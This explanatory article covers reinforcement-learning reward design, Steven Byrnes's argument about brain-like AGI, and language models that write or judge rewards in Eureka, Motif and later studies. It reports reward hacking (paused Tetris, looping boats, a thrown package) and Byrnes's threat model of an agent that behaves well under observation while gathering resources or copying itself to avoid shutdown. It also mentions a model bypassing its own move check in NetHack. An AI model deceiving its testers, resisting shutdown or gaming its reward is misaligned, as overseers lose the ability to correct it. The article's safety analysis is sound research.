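# Language models as reward functions and critics for brain-like learning agents

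## How a learning agent gets its values from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what just happened, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Such agents made the news in the 2010s, when they learned to play Atari games and Go at a superhuman level. Language models, which learn chiefly by predicting text that people have written, got most of the attention in the 2020s, though reinforcement learning is now part of their training too.

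Anyone who builds a learning agent has to decide what earns reward. In Go, one line of code can reward winning, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent for an agent that is to run a household or a company. Since 2023, researchers have tried using language models either to write the scoring rule as a program or to look at what the agent did and score it. Most of that work concerns games and simulated robots. It also matters because some researchers expect a later kind of AI that would learn mainly from reward, somewhat as animals do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls the version he expects brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). If he is right about how it would work, its reward function will largely determine whether it cares about people. This raises the question of whether a language model could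 supply a reward good enough to make it do so.

### Reward, value and plans

A cleaning robot's designers might give it a reward of 1 when it docks at its charger and 0 at every other moment. This scoring rule is the reward function. The robot also has a policy, which is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation, and it may have a world model, which it uses to predict what its actions will lead to. Its value function is its learned estimate of how much reward it will get from its current situation onward.

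The usual definitions appear in Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on from now onwards, its return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. The value V(s) of a state s is the average return the agent can expect if it starts from s and follows its policy.

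A return consists of the first reward plus the discounted return from the next state. So if the value function were exactly right, V(s) would equal, on average, r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state that follows s. Early in learning it is not right, and the size of the mismatch tells the agent what to change. This mismatch is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the robot stands in the hall, where V = 0.4, and rolls to the doorway of the charging room, where V = 0.9. It has not docked yet, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9,

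δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.41.

The step went better than the robot's estimate for the hall implied, so the learning algorithm raises that estimate by a fraction of δ. If the fraction is a tenth, V(hall) goes from 0.4 to 0.441. Ten such trips, with the doorway still at 0.9, would bring it to about 0.67, and many more would bring it close to 0.81.

The hall gained value in that update without any reward, because the doorway already had value from earlier dockings. When the robot docks and the task ends, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the doorway's value rises to 0.91. The reward comes at the charger, and its effect on the values spreads backwards from there, one visited state at a time.

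In many designs the value function also trains the policy. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling (2020)* describes the policy as an actor, which chooses each step, and the value function as a critic, which provides feedback on whether that step was good or bad. In this technical sense a critic is always part of the agent, so a language model that scores the agent from outside is called a judge.

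When the robot plans, its world model predicts that turning left leads to the charging room and turning right leads to the kitchen. The reward function scores only what has already happened, so the robot compares the learned values of the two destinations and turns left. If someone took the charger away overnight, the robot still turns left, because its learned value for the doorway is still 0.91. Only when it reaches the empty corner does the missing reward produce a negative error (0 + 0 − 0.91), which lowers the doorway's value to about 0.82. Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why he expects alignment to be hard, relies on this order, in which an agent chooses its plans by consulting the value function and the reward function corrects the value function afterwards. A chess program is one partial exception, because it knows the rules of the game and can apply the rule for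 winning to an imagined position. But unless it can search to the end of the game, it still needs to estimate what that position will lead to.

The agent's values still originate in the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines swapping the signs of the reward in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, so that losing earns +1 and winning −1. The same learning code would then produce a superhuman player of the opposite game. The reward function is a tiny part of the source code but determines what the rest is for, and Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend only a few paragraphs on it.

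### Byrnes's picture of the brain

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's view that the human brain has a similar division between a part that learns and a part that scores. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will turn out. The steering subsystem is smaller and consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, with contributions from regions such as the pallidum. Evolution fixed most of its rules. It supplies the rewards, which are positive for eating when hungry, play and company, and negative for pain. It also has its own crude vision through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

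People find many things rewarding or painful that no fixed rule could name, which is a problem for this picture. A young researcher who blunders in front of a scientist she admires feels shame, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as the one that goes with crying or goosebumps. Connections that help the prediction survive, and the others fade. Eventually a thought alone can activate the assessor, and the steering subsystem can react to that. One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, so it is similar to V in the equation above. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of others. If this account is right, the brain's reward depends partly on what a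 person is thinking as well as on what she does, whereas ordinary reward functions in AI don't depend on the agent's thoughts.

Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types sits in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built a fairly uniform learner and an elaborate teacher. In songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the song the bird memorised from its tutor, so in this case the brain computes a reward from something learned. These findings support the general layout of learner and teacher much more than they support Thought Assessors, which Byrnes has not yet fully worked out as biology or as an algorithm.

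Neuroscientists also dispute how far the brain is a reinforcement learner. The best argument that it is one comes from dopamine neurons, some of which respond much as a temporal-difference error would. In the discussion under his essay on reward functions, Byrnes calls the claim "definitely controversial" and attributes much of the dispute to definitions. The brain does not run the algorithms that AI researchers now publish as reinforcement learning, but psychologists used the term before AI researchers did, to mean that animals repeat actions that have been rewarded. Byrnes has argued the point with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh and guesses that dozens of other schools of thought have their own objections. For AI values, the dispute matters less than whether someone builds a powerful agent on this plan, and the brain is Byrnes's main reason for thinking that it can be done.

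### Imitation and reward as sources of behaviour

Today's language models mostly behave decently, and Byrnes does not think this is a pretense. He credits pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. When the next letter in the text is "a", training adjusts the model so that it outputs "a" in that context. Training thus turns observed human writing directly into model behavior.

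Byrnes holds that this doesn't happen in a brain, where hearing a word and saying it are separate processes. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a similar point in the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He says a pupil can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can show her which muscles to move to say it. People do imitate one another, but Byrnes argues that they do so because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. In his account, this is why they copy a skateboarder they admire and avoid copying one they despise.

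He uses admittedly made-up numbers to illustrate how much of a language model comes from imitation. The chance that a model writes a correct proof of some hard theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning on people's ratings and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten of improvement. Later training selects from behaviours the model has already learned by imitation. Because people in human writing are seldom kind in order to set up a betrayal, the model seldom uses kindness that way either.

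A brain-like AGI, as Byrnes conceives it, would have no such phase. Suppose an agent without social drives watches a man named Ahmed wait in a queue and get an ice cream. It learns that queues lead to ice cream, and it may learn a good deal about what Ahmed wants. But it won't want to queue unless it already likes ice cream, and it won't care about Ahmed. Most people watching would feel something on Ahmed's behalf, or at least care what he thinks of them, because their steering subsystems are built that way. The agent would treat him like any other mechanism in its surroundings, and would be kind only when that served its goals. Byrnes therefore expects such agents to be callous by default, unless their designers find a reward function that makes kindness good in itself. He thinks the human genome does this with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but admits that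 nobody knows what those lines are.

This argument is strongest against an agent that starts from nothing, and it is less clear how it applies to mixed designs. One commenter under the reward-function essay objects that pretraining supplies only potential behaviour, and that a model becomes well behaved mostly through the reinforcement learning that follows. Byrnes expects that as companies train language models harder on tasks where only success counts, the share of imitation will shrink and the models will become less decent. Not everyone working on successors to these models wants to drop pretraining. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, says in the same interview that he doesn't object to pretraining, but to the fact that a model stops learning once people begin to use it. A successor of the kind Javed describes could begin with habits copied from people and then spend years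 learning from reward. It is unclear how long those habits would last, and it would depend a great deal on the reward.

### Two ways for values to go wrong

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the reward function in a way that its designers did not want. One of Byrnes's examples is PlayFun, a program that learned to play video games and paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, with its scoring function working as written. Byrnes still worries about such literal-minded failures because the reward function of a brain-like AGI would be code, and the agent's desires would form around what that code computes, even if its programmers meant something else. Many researchers have stopped worrying about them, now that language models usually give plain-English requests their plain reading.

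Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the value function, which the agent learned from past rewards, disagrees with the reward function in a new situation. It can happen even when the reward function is correct. For example, a person may refuse an addictive drug because her value function rates taking it as bad, even though her brain's reward function would score the drug very highly. Since she never takes it, she never gets the reward that would have changed her mind. Most people would consider this mismatch fortunate, but in an AI it could be disastrous. If the value function gives a high rating to a plan to copy the agent to an outside computer, or to rewrite its reward function, correcting the value function afterwards would be too late.

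Byrnes thinks that people who work on language models overrate the danger of goal misgeneralisation in other settings, because they picture a system whose values are frozen after training. An agent that never stops learning is corrected soon after almost any mistake, as the robot was when it found the charger missing. The danger remains for actions that can't be undone and for experiences that the agent deliberately avoids. A language model that sets the reward could help directly with specification gaming, for example by scoring a paused game as an evasion. It would help less directly with goal misgeneralisation, because the agent chooses actions using its own value function, not the language model's scores.

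### Who expects such agents, and who is building them

Byrnes says that Sutton, David Silver and Yann LeCun also expect the field to turn back towards agents of this kind. All three had companies by late 2026.

Silver played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top StarCraft II players, and will lead it at Ineffable.

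In July, Nichols (2026) reported the founding of Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company, in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The company hopes to run an agent on 20 watts one day. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible for a trillion-parameter model with present hardware but might become possible in five to ten years. The company's design, which Sutton presented in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, is a reinforcement learner with a world model. Every component keeps learning, and the agent invents its own abstractions to plan with. Sutton says the field has hardly begun on this, and he can think of almost no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it.

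LeCun fits the group less well. He left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI Labs, and considers language models a dead end (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports a first round of $1.03 billion. His plan relies more on prediction than on trial and error. But it includes a module that scores outcomes, which he calls the intrinsic cost module, and Byrnes's worry about reward functions applies to that module too.

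Over two billion dollars of seed money is evidence of little more than that serious people think the idea is worth pursuing. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, treats a change of technological paradigm as one of four routes beyond AGI, along with bigger models, better coordination among many agents, and AI that improves itself. According to a Russian summary of the essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), researchers have not agreed on whether existing designs can be developed to support continual learning and world-modelling or must be replaced. Asterisk concedes that if large language models turn out to need no replacement, Byrnes's account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

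### Where a language model could come in

Byrnes imagines a future source-code repository with an empty space marked "reward function", and says nobody knows what to put there. He thinks the existing proposals are badly flawed, including Silver and Sutton's from 2025.

A language model might end up in that space for two reasons. One is that language models may help to design the successor. Genewein's account of self-improvement includes AI reworking model architectures and learning algorithms, and engineers who let a language model write the learning algorithm will probably let it draft the reward function too. The other is that language models know something about what people value, because they learn from text full of people praising, resenting and forgiving one another. If the cleaning robot knocks over a toddler on its way to the charger, a language model can recognise that something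 has gone wrong even if no designer anticipated it. A modest version of the idea is already in textbooks. Murphy describes a reward that uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text. The model turns the camera image and a sentence stating the goal into two lists of numbers, and the reward is higher the more closely the lists match. Knowing what people value is different from caring about it, but a reward function only has to score correctly. Any caring would have to develop in the agent that learns from the scores.

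A language model could do this job in several different ways. It could write reward code before training starts, adding points for docking and subtracting points for each collision. People can read and correct such code, and it takes almost no compute to run. However, the code can use only what the robot's software can measure, and the language model is no longer involved when the robot meets a case the code doesn't cover.

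A language model could instead judge behaviour while the agent learns, from a video or a written log. It can respond to rudeness or recklessness, for which no sensor exists. Running a large model at every step is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a small network, called a reward model, to predict its verdicts, and the agent learns from those predictions. The judge has access only to what the video or log contains, and Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded only for its outward behaviour will learn not to get caught.

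A third use of the language model would be to read the agent's thoughts and reward or penalise a plan before the agent carries it out. This is the closest to what Thought Assessors are supposed to do in the brain. It would also deal with the awkward order of events in the missing charger example, since the feedback would come before the agent acted. But the agent's internal states would have to be translated into a form the language model could process, and a brain-like AGI would constantly be inventing new concepts.

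Finally, a language model could teach the agent for a while and then withdraw, much as parents do, but what the agent learned can fade once the rewards stop. Suppose the model has been giving a reward of 1 for some considerate act, and the agent has come to value the situation that leads to it at 0.91. The next time, with no reward, the temporal-difference error is −0.91. The value drops to about 0.82 and keeps falling with each repetition. An agent that goes on learning will keep the lesson only if some other reward has taken over by then, or if it has come to value the lesson enough to avoid whatever would undo it.

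## Eureka: a language model writes the reward as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA and three American universities, is the usual reference point for work on reward code. The researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, to write reward functions for simulated robots, and compared the results with reward functions that robotics researchers had written by hand.

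### How the search works

People mostly design rewards by trial and error. They guess a formula, train an agent on it, look at what the agent does and change the formula. Eureka automates this process. Let R be a candidate reward function, A(R) the agent trained on R, and F the task metric, a measure of success that people supply. Eureka searches for the R that maximizes F(A(R)). Nobody can work out this value by reading R, so every candidate requires a training run.

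A round begins with a prompt that gives GPT-4 a plain description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the program can measure, such as joint angles and fingertip positions. For the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand, one description is "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". GPT-4 answers with 16 reward functions in Python, each combining separately named terms. Some crash, but the 16 are independent attempts, and on every task at least one in the first batch ran.

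The simulator then trains an agent on each working candidate with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and F scores the agents. GPT-4 receives the best-scoring reward function and a text record of how each of its terms, and F itself, changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this record reward reflection. Their prompt advises GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes, because the agent has found no way to improve it. GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions. With five rounds per run and five runs per task, it writes up to 400 candidates for each task. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

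For the cleaning robot that has to find its charger, a first attempt in this style might look as follows (the example is invented):

```python
def compute_reward(robot_pos, charger_pos, bump_force, docked):
    distance = norm(charger_pos - robot_pos)       # in metres
    closeness = exp(-distance / 2.0)
    bump_penalty = min(bump_force / 10.0, 1.0)
    dock_bonus = 1.0 if docked else 0.0

    total = 0.3 * closeness - 0.5 * bump_penalty + 10.0 * dock_bonus
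    return total, {"closeness": closeness,
                   "bump_penalty": bump_penalty,
                   "dock_bonus": dock_bonus}
```

At every step, the closeness term adds a reward that increases as the robot gets nearer the charger, with about 0.04 at 4 metres and 0.285 at 10 centimetres. The bump penalty subtracts up to 0.5 for a collision. The dock bonus adds 10 for docking, which ends the task. Without the closeness term, a robot that starts in a distant room might never dock by accident, and would then have no reward to learn from. The function also returns each term separately, to be included in the record sent back to GPT-4.

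This version has a bug. A robot that parks 10 centimetres short of the charger receives a reward of 0.285 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth 0.285 / (1 − 0.99) = 28.5, against about 10 for docking, so a well-trained agent would park. If F is the share of attempts that end in docking, the training record will contain an F that stays at zero while closeness climbs to almost 1. A good revision would reward progress toward the charger since the last step, so that a parked robot gets no reward.

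### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers, a drone and pairs of hands that had to pass objects or open bottles. They report that GPT-4's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, but this figure seems to include ties. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 in the other, and those 24 tasks make up the 83%.

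The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent trained with F itself as the reward and 1 is the score of an agent trained with the human-written reward. Eureka's scores on a few tasks were very high, so the team limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The PPO settings suited the human rewards, which biased the comparison in their favor. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it could choose among hundreds of candidates using the same F that decided the comparison, while the human rewards were used as published.

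Cutting the training record down to the values of F alone lowered the average score on the nine-task benchmark by 28.6%, with larger losses for the more complicated robots. Writing 16 candidates and then 16 revisions also worked better than writing 32 candidates in one go.

Eureka's showpiece is a simulated Shadow Hand that twirls a pen, which Ma and colleagues say nobody had managed before. Eureka first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and an agent learned to do that. The agent then practised a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin, using the same reward, and learned to complete many spins in a row. Agents trained on only one of the two stages did not complete a single spin.

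### Who chooses the goal

People, not GPT-4, chose the goal in all of these tests. For the running humanoid, F is the distance it gains at each step. For a robot arm pulling a cabinet door, F is 1 once the door is open past a set point. Metrics like these take one line of code each, but they make poor rewards, mainly because an untrained agent seldom satisfies them.

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) compared two kinds of reward on ten tasks for two robot hands. Agents rewarded with the success metric itself succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. With the best reward code Eureka found and the same training settings, they succeeded 79% of the time.

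So the language model contributes a reward that an agent can learn from, for a goal that somebody else has set. This is useful, and people are not especially good at it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a human-written reward to start from, the result beat both that reward and the one Eureka wrote unaided, even where the human reward was poor. They suspect that people know which measurements matter but are less good at turning them into a reward an agent can learn from. Doing this well requires knowledge of physics, programming and how learning algorithms behave. It doesn't require a view about which goals are worth having, and a high score on F would not show whether the model has one.

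The team also tried leaving F out, because the humanoid's F measures only speed and people may also care how a robot runs. A person watched the humanoid and typed comments in everyday language, and GPT-4 wrote one revised reward per round. Twenty students then compared videos, and a large majority preferred the new runner to the one from the ordinary Eureka search. The new runner was slightly slower but had a steadier gait, as the person had asked. GPT-4's role was to turn the person's preferences into code.

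### A reward that suits one learner

A reward function that works well for one agent can fail with another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a small grid world where an agent has to keep itself fed. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The task metric counts the steps it spends without hunger. A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

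They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the task metric. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the process. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons. With one reward function, agents averaged a score of 232,055 over training with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

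Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in the field to design a reward for the same world. Of the 22 whose entries they could test for overfitting, 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. More than half of the 30 submitted a reward that was wrong for some layouts of the grid, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing there. Most had rated how good each state was and forgotten that an agent adds up its rewards over time. One entry made the same mistake as in the parked cleaning robot example, because its reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever.

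This is a single toy world with simple learners. But Eureka looks especially exposed to the problem because it tests every candidate reward with one algorithm under fixed settings, so it can select a reward that happens to suit a quirk of that algorithm. Nobody has yet written the learning algorithm of a brain-like AGI, and reward code tuned on today's agents might not suit it. Engineers would then have to repeat the search with the new learner.

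### Doing without a human metric

Many later systems keep F and improve the search. REvolve evolves a population of reward functions, and *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges them in a tree and prompts the language model for a version with a "higher task score". Li and colleagues tested both, along with their own system, which gives most of the search to a language-model agent. The agent can consult the record of every past candidate, including the failures, and decide what to try next. With a limit of 128 candidates per method, their system reached 92% success on the two-handed tasks, and Eureka reached 79%. They deliberately prevented the agent from running the scoring program or editing its records.

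Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka still depends on a human "oracle" to define good performance. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a person describes the robot and the objective in words, and the language model generates both the metrics and the rewards. They report results as good as Eureka's or better, but the average candidate fails, so a user has to run the search several times and keep the best result. If the language model misinterprets the objective, the same error can also enter both the reward and the metric meant to test it, and the search would then appear to succeed.

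A different Ma led a Sony AI study with a goal that is hard to measure, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted a racing-game driver that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the team trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model then judged the agents in pairs, using video and driving data. One of the researchers commented on the overall winner's driving, and the language model revised its reward.

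The team ran this process ten times. All ten final drivers stayed within its limits on collisions and on leaving the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy, Sony's own superhuman driver. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the researcher, only three of the ten stayed within the limits. With human comments but no judge and only one candidate per round, eight did. The researcher's comments therefore seem to have improved clean driving more than the judge did. The judge still agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which the experts agreed with one another.

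A judge can also catch faults that F misses. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lee, Subramanian and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package, and F scored this as a success because the package reached the target. In Lee's system, a vision-language model scores videos of each agent on every step of the instruction and explains what went wrong. After detecting in one round that the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso, the system changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact that is zero unless both hands touch it.

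Agents on this task reached full success early in the search, when their rating for following the instruction was only 0.30 out of 1. The rating later rose to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, the system averaged a rating of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate was slightly lower. Another OpenAI model gave these ratings, so they would not reveal a blind spot shared by both models.

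*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the behavioural gap, the mismatch between what a user had in mind and what the agent learned. In its example, a robot dog that should trot pulls itself along by its front legs and drags the back ones, yet still earns a high reward for moving forward. The system has a video model describe and criticise every trained agent, and bases its final choice on those descriptions. People preferred its agents to those of rival methods in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, and the team ran one of the trots it produced on a physical robot dog.

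Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured the gaits directly, which provides a check on the judge's scores. On a sideways crawl, their agent received the judge's highest score, 4.44 out of 5, but had a measured accuracy of only 48%. An agent trained with an older method received 2.72 from the judge but had a measured accuracy of 65%. Either the judge or the measurement failed to capture something about crawling, and a developer who relied on the judge alone would not have seen the disagreement.

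### When the agent can see the correction coming

All these systems still produce a program that people can read, which is an advantage over a reward model trained on a judge's comparisons. This should appeal to Byrnes, whose reply to Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, urges them to write out their reward function as pseudocode and think through its consequences. He adds that putting a second learning algorithm inside the reward function changes the form of specification gaming but doesn't eliminate it.

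Readable code makes loopholes easier to find, but someone still has to find them. Byrnes considers an agent whose user wants to get fitter and whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Anyone could read that reward function, but a capable agent could still exploit it by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise without end. Better sensors would help, but none can measure whether a person is well.

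Someone would notice the paint shaker at the first trial, and the next version of the code would rule it out. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop. Programmers train the agent and see what it does, and if that is wrong, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners spun in circles, on fire, because that scored points, and its programmers could respond by rewarding waypoints along the course. In Eureka, a language model takes the programmer's place in the loop. Byrnes thinks the loop is a great approach for now and will remain one for a while.

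The loop works as long as people can tell when an agent is bad and can still change it. Byrnes argues that neither condition would hold for a sufficiently good planner. Good planners prepare for obstacles, as a person does by packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. If an agent wants something its programmers would object to, and knows that they switch off agents that show such wishes, their intervention is another obstacle to plan around. The agent can behave well while they are watching, and meanwhile gather resources or copy itself to a computer they don't control. Byrnes expects each generation of agents to be more impressive and more profitable than the last until they reach this level, and the danger to arrive rather suddenly once they do.

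Suppose reward function R₁ produces an agent that wants what F measures, while R₂ produces one that wants something else but understands that a low score would get it replaced. Both agents do well on the test and F(A(R₁)) = F(A(R₂)), so Eureka's search has no basis for choosing R₁ over R₂. Trying more candidates would not help, and neither would a judge who watches videos, because the two agents behave alike throughout the test.

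None of this applies to the agents in the experiments above. To deceive its testers, an agent would have to understand its situation and care about what happens after the test. A simulated hand doesn't know that researchers will discard it, and it can gain nothing after the episode ends. Byrnes grants that a reward confined to, say, the next hour might reduce the danger, but he thinks it would also give up the long-range planning that people would build such an agent for.

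The best reply to Byrnes is that developers will not go from training simulated hands to building a highly skilled deceiver in one step. A commenter under his essay is inclined to think that they will have to solve specification gaming anyway to reach extreme capabilities. If so, they would have the tools by the time they needed them. Developers also have some commercial reason to solve it, because an agent that fakes its results is less useful. Clumsy deceivers would probably appear before skilled ones, and developers would learn from them which rewards to avoid.

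Byrnes expects such warning signs too, but he thinks developers would use the debugging loop to make them disappear, congratulate themselves and carry on. He appears to be the commenter who concedes that the loop should keep working for systems like OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, because flagrant lying is as easy to penalise as a wrong answer in mathematics. He is concerned about later agents that rely far more on reinforcement learning.

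Much then depends on whether a reward function that developers have corrected on weak agents stays good when a strong agent learns from it. In the Gran Turismo study, Michel Ma and colleagues chose rewards by looking at agents trained for 300 epochs, then trained the final agents for 1,500. With human comments, all ten final agents still drove within the limits. This is mildly encouraging, but five times as much training with the same algorithm is a small step. In Booth's grid world, however, a change of algorithm was enough to ruin a good reward. Those failures were at least visible, because the agents never learned the task. A much stronger agent would probably learn the task, but it might also find loopholes in the code that no weaker agent could use.

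## Motif: a language model's preferences become a drive

Reward code can score only what a program can measure. Nobody can list in advance everything worth noticing in a large and varied world, so it may be better to have a language model judge events than write formulas. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tested this in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player explores levels full of monsters and traps, and wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the entrance. Each game has a newly generated dungeon, and a player who dies has to start a new game.

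An agent that starts from nothing doesn't know that keys are useful or that doors lead somewhere, which most people know before they start to play. Motif is meant to take this common sense from Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and turn it into a reward. The agent itself contains no language model. It is a fairly small network that learns with PPO, the same algorithm as in Eureka.

Motif uses Llama 2 as a judge because evaluating is often easier than acting. A language model made no progress when the team had it play NetHack directly. Language models have since become better players. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 playing the game with its own program to check risky moves. An early version bypassed this check and died with a score of 576, while a later one used it and reached 25,822. Motif is still relevant to brain-like AGI because its learner is not a language model.

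### From comparisons to a reward

NetHack prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from agents at many stages of training and put them into 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they prompted the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages and name the one that showed more progress, or neither. The prompt included a hint to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. Llama 2 did not receive the map, the agent's health or its actions.

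The team then fitted a reward model, which reads a message and outputs a number r. It used the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Suppose the network gives "The door opens." a reward of 2 and "It's solid stone." a reward of 0.5. Since exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0.5) = 1.65, the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers the door is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.818. If Llama 2 prefers the door, the training error is −ln(0.818) = 0.20, and training moves the two rewards only a little further apart. If it prefers the stone, the error is −ln(0.182) = 1.70, and training pushes the rewards towards each other much harder. An answer of "neither" also pulls them together.

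Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the probability at 0.82. Comparisons therefore show which of two messages is better, but not whether either is good. The team had to choose a scale and a zero point separately. They subtracted the average reward, divided by the standard deviation, and set the reward of every message below the median to zero. They then divided the remaining rewards by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message that has a reward of 1.6 the first time has a reward of 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third.

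This count proved essential. Without it, the reward kept encouraging the agent to pick up armour and weapons that its limited set of actions did not let it use, and the agent got stuck in endless loops. The cut at the median was meant to remove noise from imperfect judgments, but it also meant that the agent received no penalty for the messages Llama 2 rated worst.

### How the agents played

An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the game's score. An agent trained on the sum of Motif's reward and the score did best. As the score's weight in the sum increased, this advantage shrank and eventually disappeared.

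The score-trained agent went down the stairs quickly, because new levels bring points and gold, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent survived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The agent trained with both rewards used these fighting skills to go deeper, though it died sooner. Some of Motif's success came from the hint in the prompt, which roughly described what the score counts. But the agent still played well without the hint, so Llama 2 could recognize progress in NetHack without it.

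Motif helped most when the game's own reward was rare. In two tasks, the agent received no reward until it reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with an added bonus for novelty. Motif's agents made significant progress, even without the task reward. In an easier task, which only required reaching the second level, the novelty bonus did better in the end.

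Many of the highest-rated messages describe a way forward, such as "You find a hidden door." and "With great effort you move the boulder." Opening a door is valuable only because of what may lie behind it, which an ordinary learner would have to discover by trial and error, as the cleaning robot did when value spread back from the charger to the hall. Motif rewards opening the door immediately, so Klissarov and colleagues compare their reward to a value function. The ratings also had flaws. They placed "It's a wall." among the top messages and had a general bias towards longer ones.

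Changing one sentence in the prompt changed how the agent played. Compared with an agent whose prompt had no hint, agents collected 106% more gold when the prompt favoured gold, killed 150% more monsters when it favoured combat, and descended 17% more often when it favoured descending. On the third-level task, success also rose with the size of the judge, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions.

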